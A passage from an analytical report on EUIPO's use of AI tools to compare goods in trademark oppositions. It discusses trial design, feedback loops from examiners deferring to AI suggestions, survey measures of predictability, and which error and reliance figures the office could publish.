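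A live trial treats similar parties differently, and the best justification is that the office doesn't yet know which way of working is more accurate. Three members should still decide every case, and both groups should keep the binding Similarity Tool and ordinary searches, so that nobody gets a worse examination than before the AI tool existed. The office should also decide in advance what difference between the groups would make it stop the trial. Closed files are safer for a first trial. Two examiners can decide the same file, one with the AI suggestion and one without, so the trial needs fewer files.

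### When a tool learns from decisions it has influenced

All three audits matter more if a tool learns from past decisions, because its own mistakes can end up in the data it learns from. According to EUIPO, its goods comparison tool uses AI to extract comparisons automatically from earlier decisions that have passed quality checks. Another program, the Similarity Feeder, links this tool to the Similarity Tool, whose pairs bind examiners. EUIPO does not explain in its description who approves a comparison before it becomes binding.

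Suppose two products are dissimilar, but examiners working alone would find them similar in 40% of cases. By chance, six of the first ten decisions find them similar, so the tool suggests "similar". Half of the examiners who would have disagreed now follow the suggestion. Of the next 100 decisions, 70 find the products similar, 40 because the examiner would have done so anyway and 30 because the examiner followed the suggestion. The tool's data now contain 76 findings of similarity out of 110, or 69%, up from 60% after the first ten.

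The tool now looks more reliable because examiners agree with it more often and its prediction is based on more decisions. Yet 30 parties have lost on this point because of a chance majority among ten early decisions. If EUIPO then tested the tool against the office's past decisions, some of those decisions would simply repeat the tool's earlier suggestions. And if the pair were added to the Similarity Tool, examiners who disagreed would no longer be free to say so.

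EUIPO's quality checks help much more if the checkers compare the goods themselves than if they only check whether the decision follows practice and gives complete reasons, since a decision with a wrong finding can do both. The office could record which findings followed a suggestion and give more weight to those that examiners reached before seeing a suggestion. It could also keep some cases permanently free of suggestions to provide clean data for training and testing. The office should quickly remove from the data any findings that the Boards reverse, but in the invented example this would remove only 20 of the 100 wrong decisions.

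### Predictable decisions and correct ones

The feedback loop makes similar cases more likely to get the same answer, but it also makes that answer less likely to follow from the law and the evidence. Consistent decisions can still be incorrect. For example, a tool that called every pair of goods dissimilar would be perfectly consistent, but it would be wrong whenever the goods were similar.

Consistent decisions let companies plan around a practice they know, and they are fairer because the result doesn't depend on which examiner gets the file. In borderline cases, where two careful examiners could defend different answers, following established practice may be the best way to decide. But these reasons apply only to defensible answers, and an office needs an independent check to know which answers are defensible.

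EUIPO's *Customer Experience Survey* (2026) measures predictability, which is close to consistency. In early 2026, 76% of respondents agreed that opposition decisions were predictable, up from 72% in 2025. However, EUIPO had removed the neutral answer, reducing the scale from seven points to six. If 8% of respondents had chosen the neutral answer in 2025 and half of them now chose "somewhat agree", the score would have risen by four points without anyone changing their mind. The scores for the duration of opposition proceedings and the timeliness of decisions rose even more, by eight points each.

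EUIPO invited 10,385 customers to its survey, and 1,085 (10.5%) took part. The reported margin of error of 2.98 points accounts for chance variation in the full sample, but not for any difference in views between customers who answered and those who did not. It would be larger for any question that only some respondents answered.

Even a perfect survey could not show whether the decisions were right. A lawyer who knows that EUIPO always makes the same mistake about fruit spreads can truthfully call its decisions predictable. Customers also chose words from a list to describe their experience. "Consistent" was one of the most popular, at 53%, but the list didn't include "correct" or "accurate". The Boards also plan to ask users about selected appeal decisions, and the topics mentioned in EUIPO's plan are clarity, consistency and usability. It would be useful to ask as well whether the Boards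 answered the losing side's main argument, since users can judge that from the text.

### What an office should publish

EUIPO says that humans make its decisions. An outsider can't test this claim from the names on a decision or from an agreement rate. The table lists what would help to test it.

| What outsiders need | What EUIPO publishes |
|---|---|
| What each tool suggests, and whether examiners see it before forming a view | A list of AI services with short descriptions, but not the order of work |
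| How often the goods comparison tool is wrong, by kind of goods and by result | No measured error rate in its public descriptions of the tool |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates, with the test method | Neither rate in those descriptions |
| The error rate in blind re-decisions, with its margin and the reviewers' disagreements | General statements that internal quality checks and outside audits had positive results |
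| Appeals and reversals, separated by whether the examiner had a suggestion | Appeals and confirmation rates by type of case |
| Faults found in a tool, and what happened to the decisions they affected | No such record in its public descriptions of the tool |

EUIPO is fairly open in other respects. Its report to the World Intellectual Property Organization for 2024 lists a public database of decisions, the Similarity Tool and regular statistics, but describes EUIPO's use of AI only in general terms. Its 2023 activity report also gives precise figures for some automated work, such as 50.8% of admissibility checks in oppositions. An outside researcher could look for weak reasons in a random sample of published decisions, but without access to the AI's suggestions could not tell whether the examiners had deferred to them.

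EUIPO already has much of what it needs for better audits. Its Stakeholder Quality Assurance Panels let outsiders examine its work, and some of their members could re-decide cases without seeing the original results. The EPO shows that an office can publish unflattering figures. Its quality report for 2024 gives the share of written opinions with invalid objections, which fell from 11.5% to 6%. The EPO's own audit department produces these figures, and they don't measure how well examiners check AI. But outsiders can follow them from year to year and ask about the method.

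The most informative new figure would be the over-reliance rate for suggestions of "dissimilar" that would end a case. EUIPO should publish the under-reliance rate with it, because managers could otherwise lower the over-reliance rate by encouraging examiners to reject more suggestions, right or wrong.

A drawback of publishing error rates is that losing parties would quote them in their appeals. But an average error rate of 5% is no evidence that a particular finding about kefir and jam is wrong, and a Board can dismiss an appeal that offers nothing else. A high error rate for dairy products would help an appellant more, since it would give the Board a reason to look closely at that comparison.
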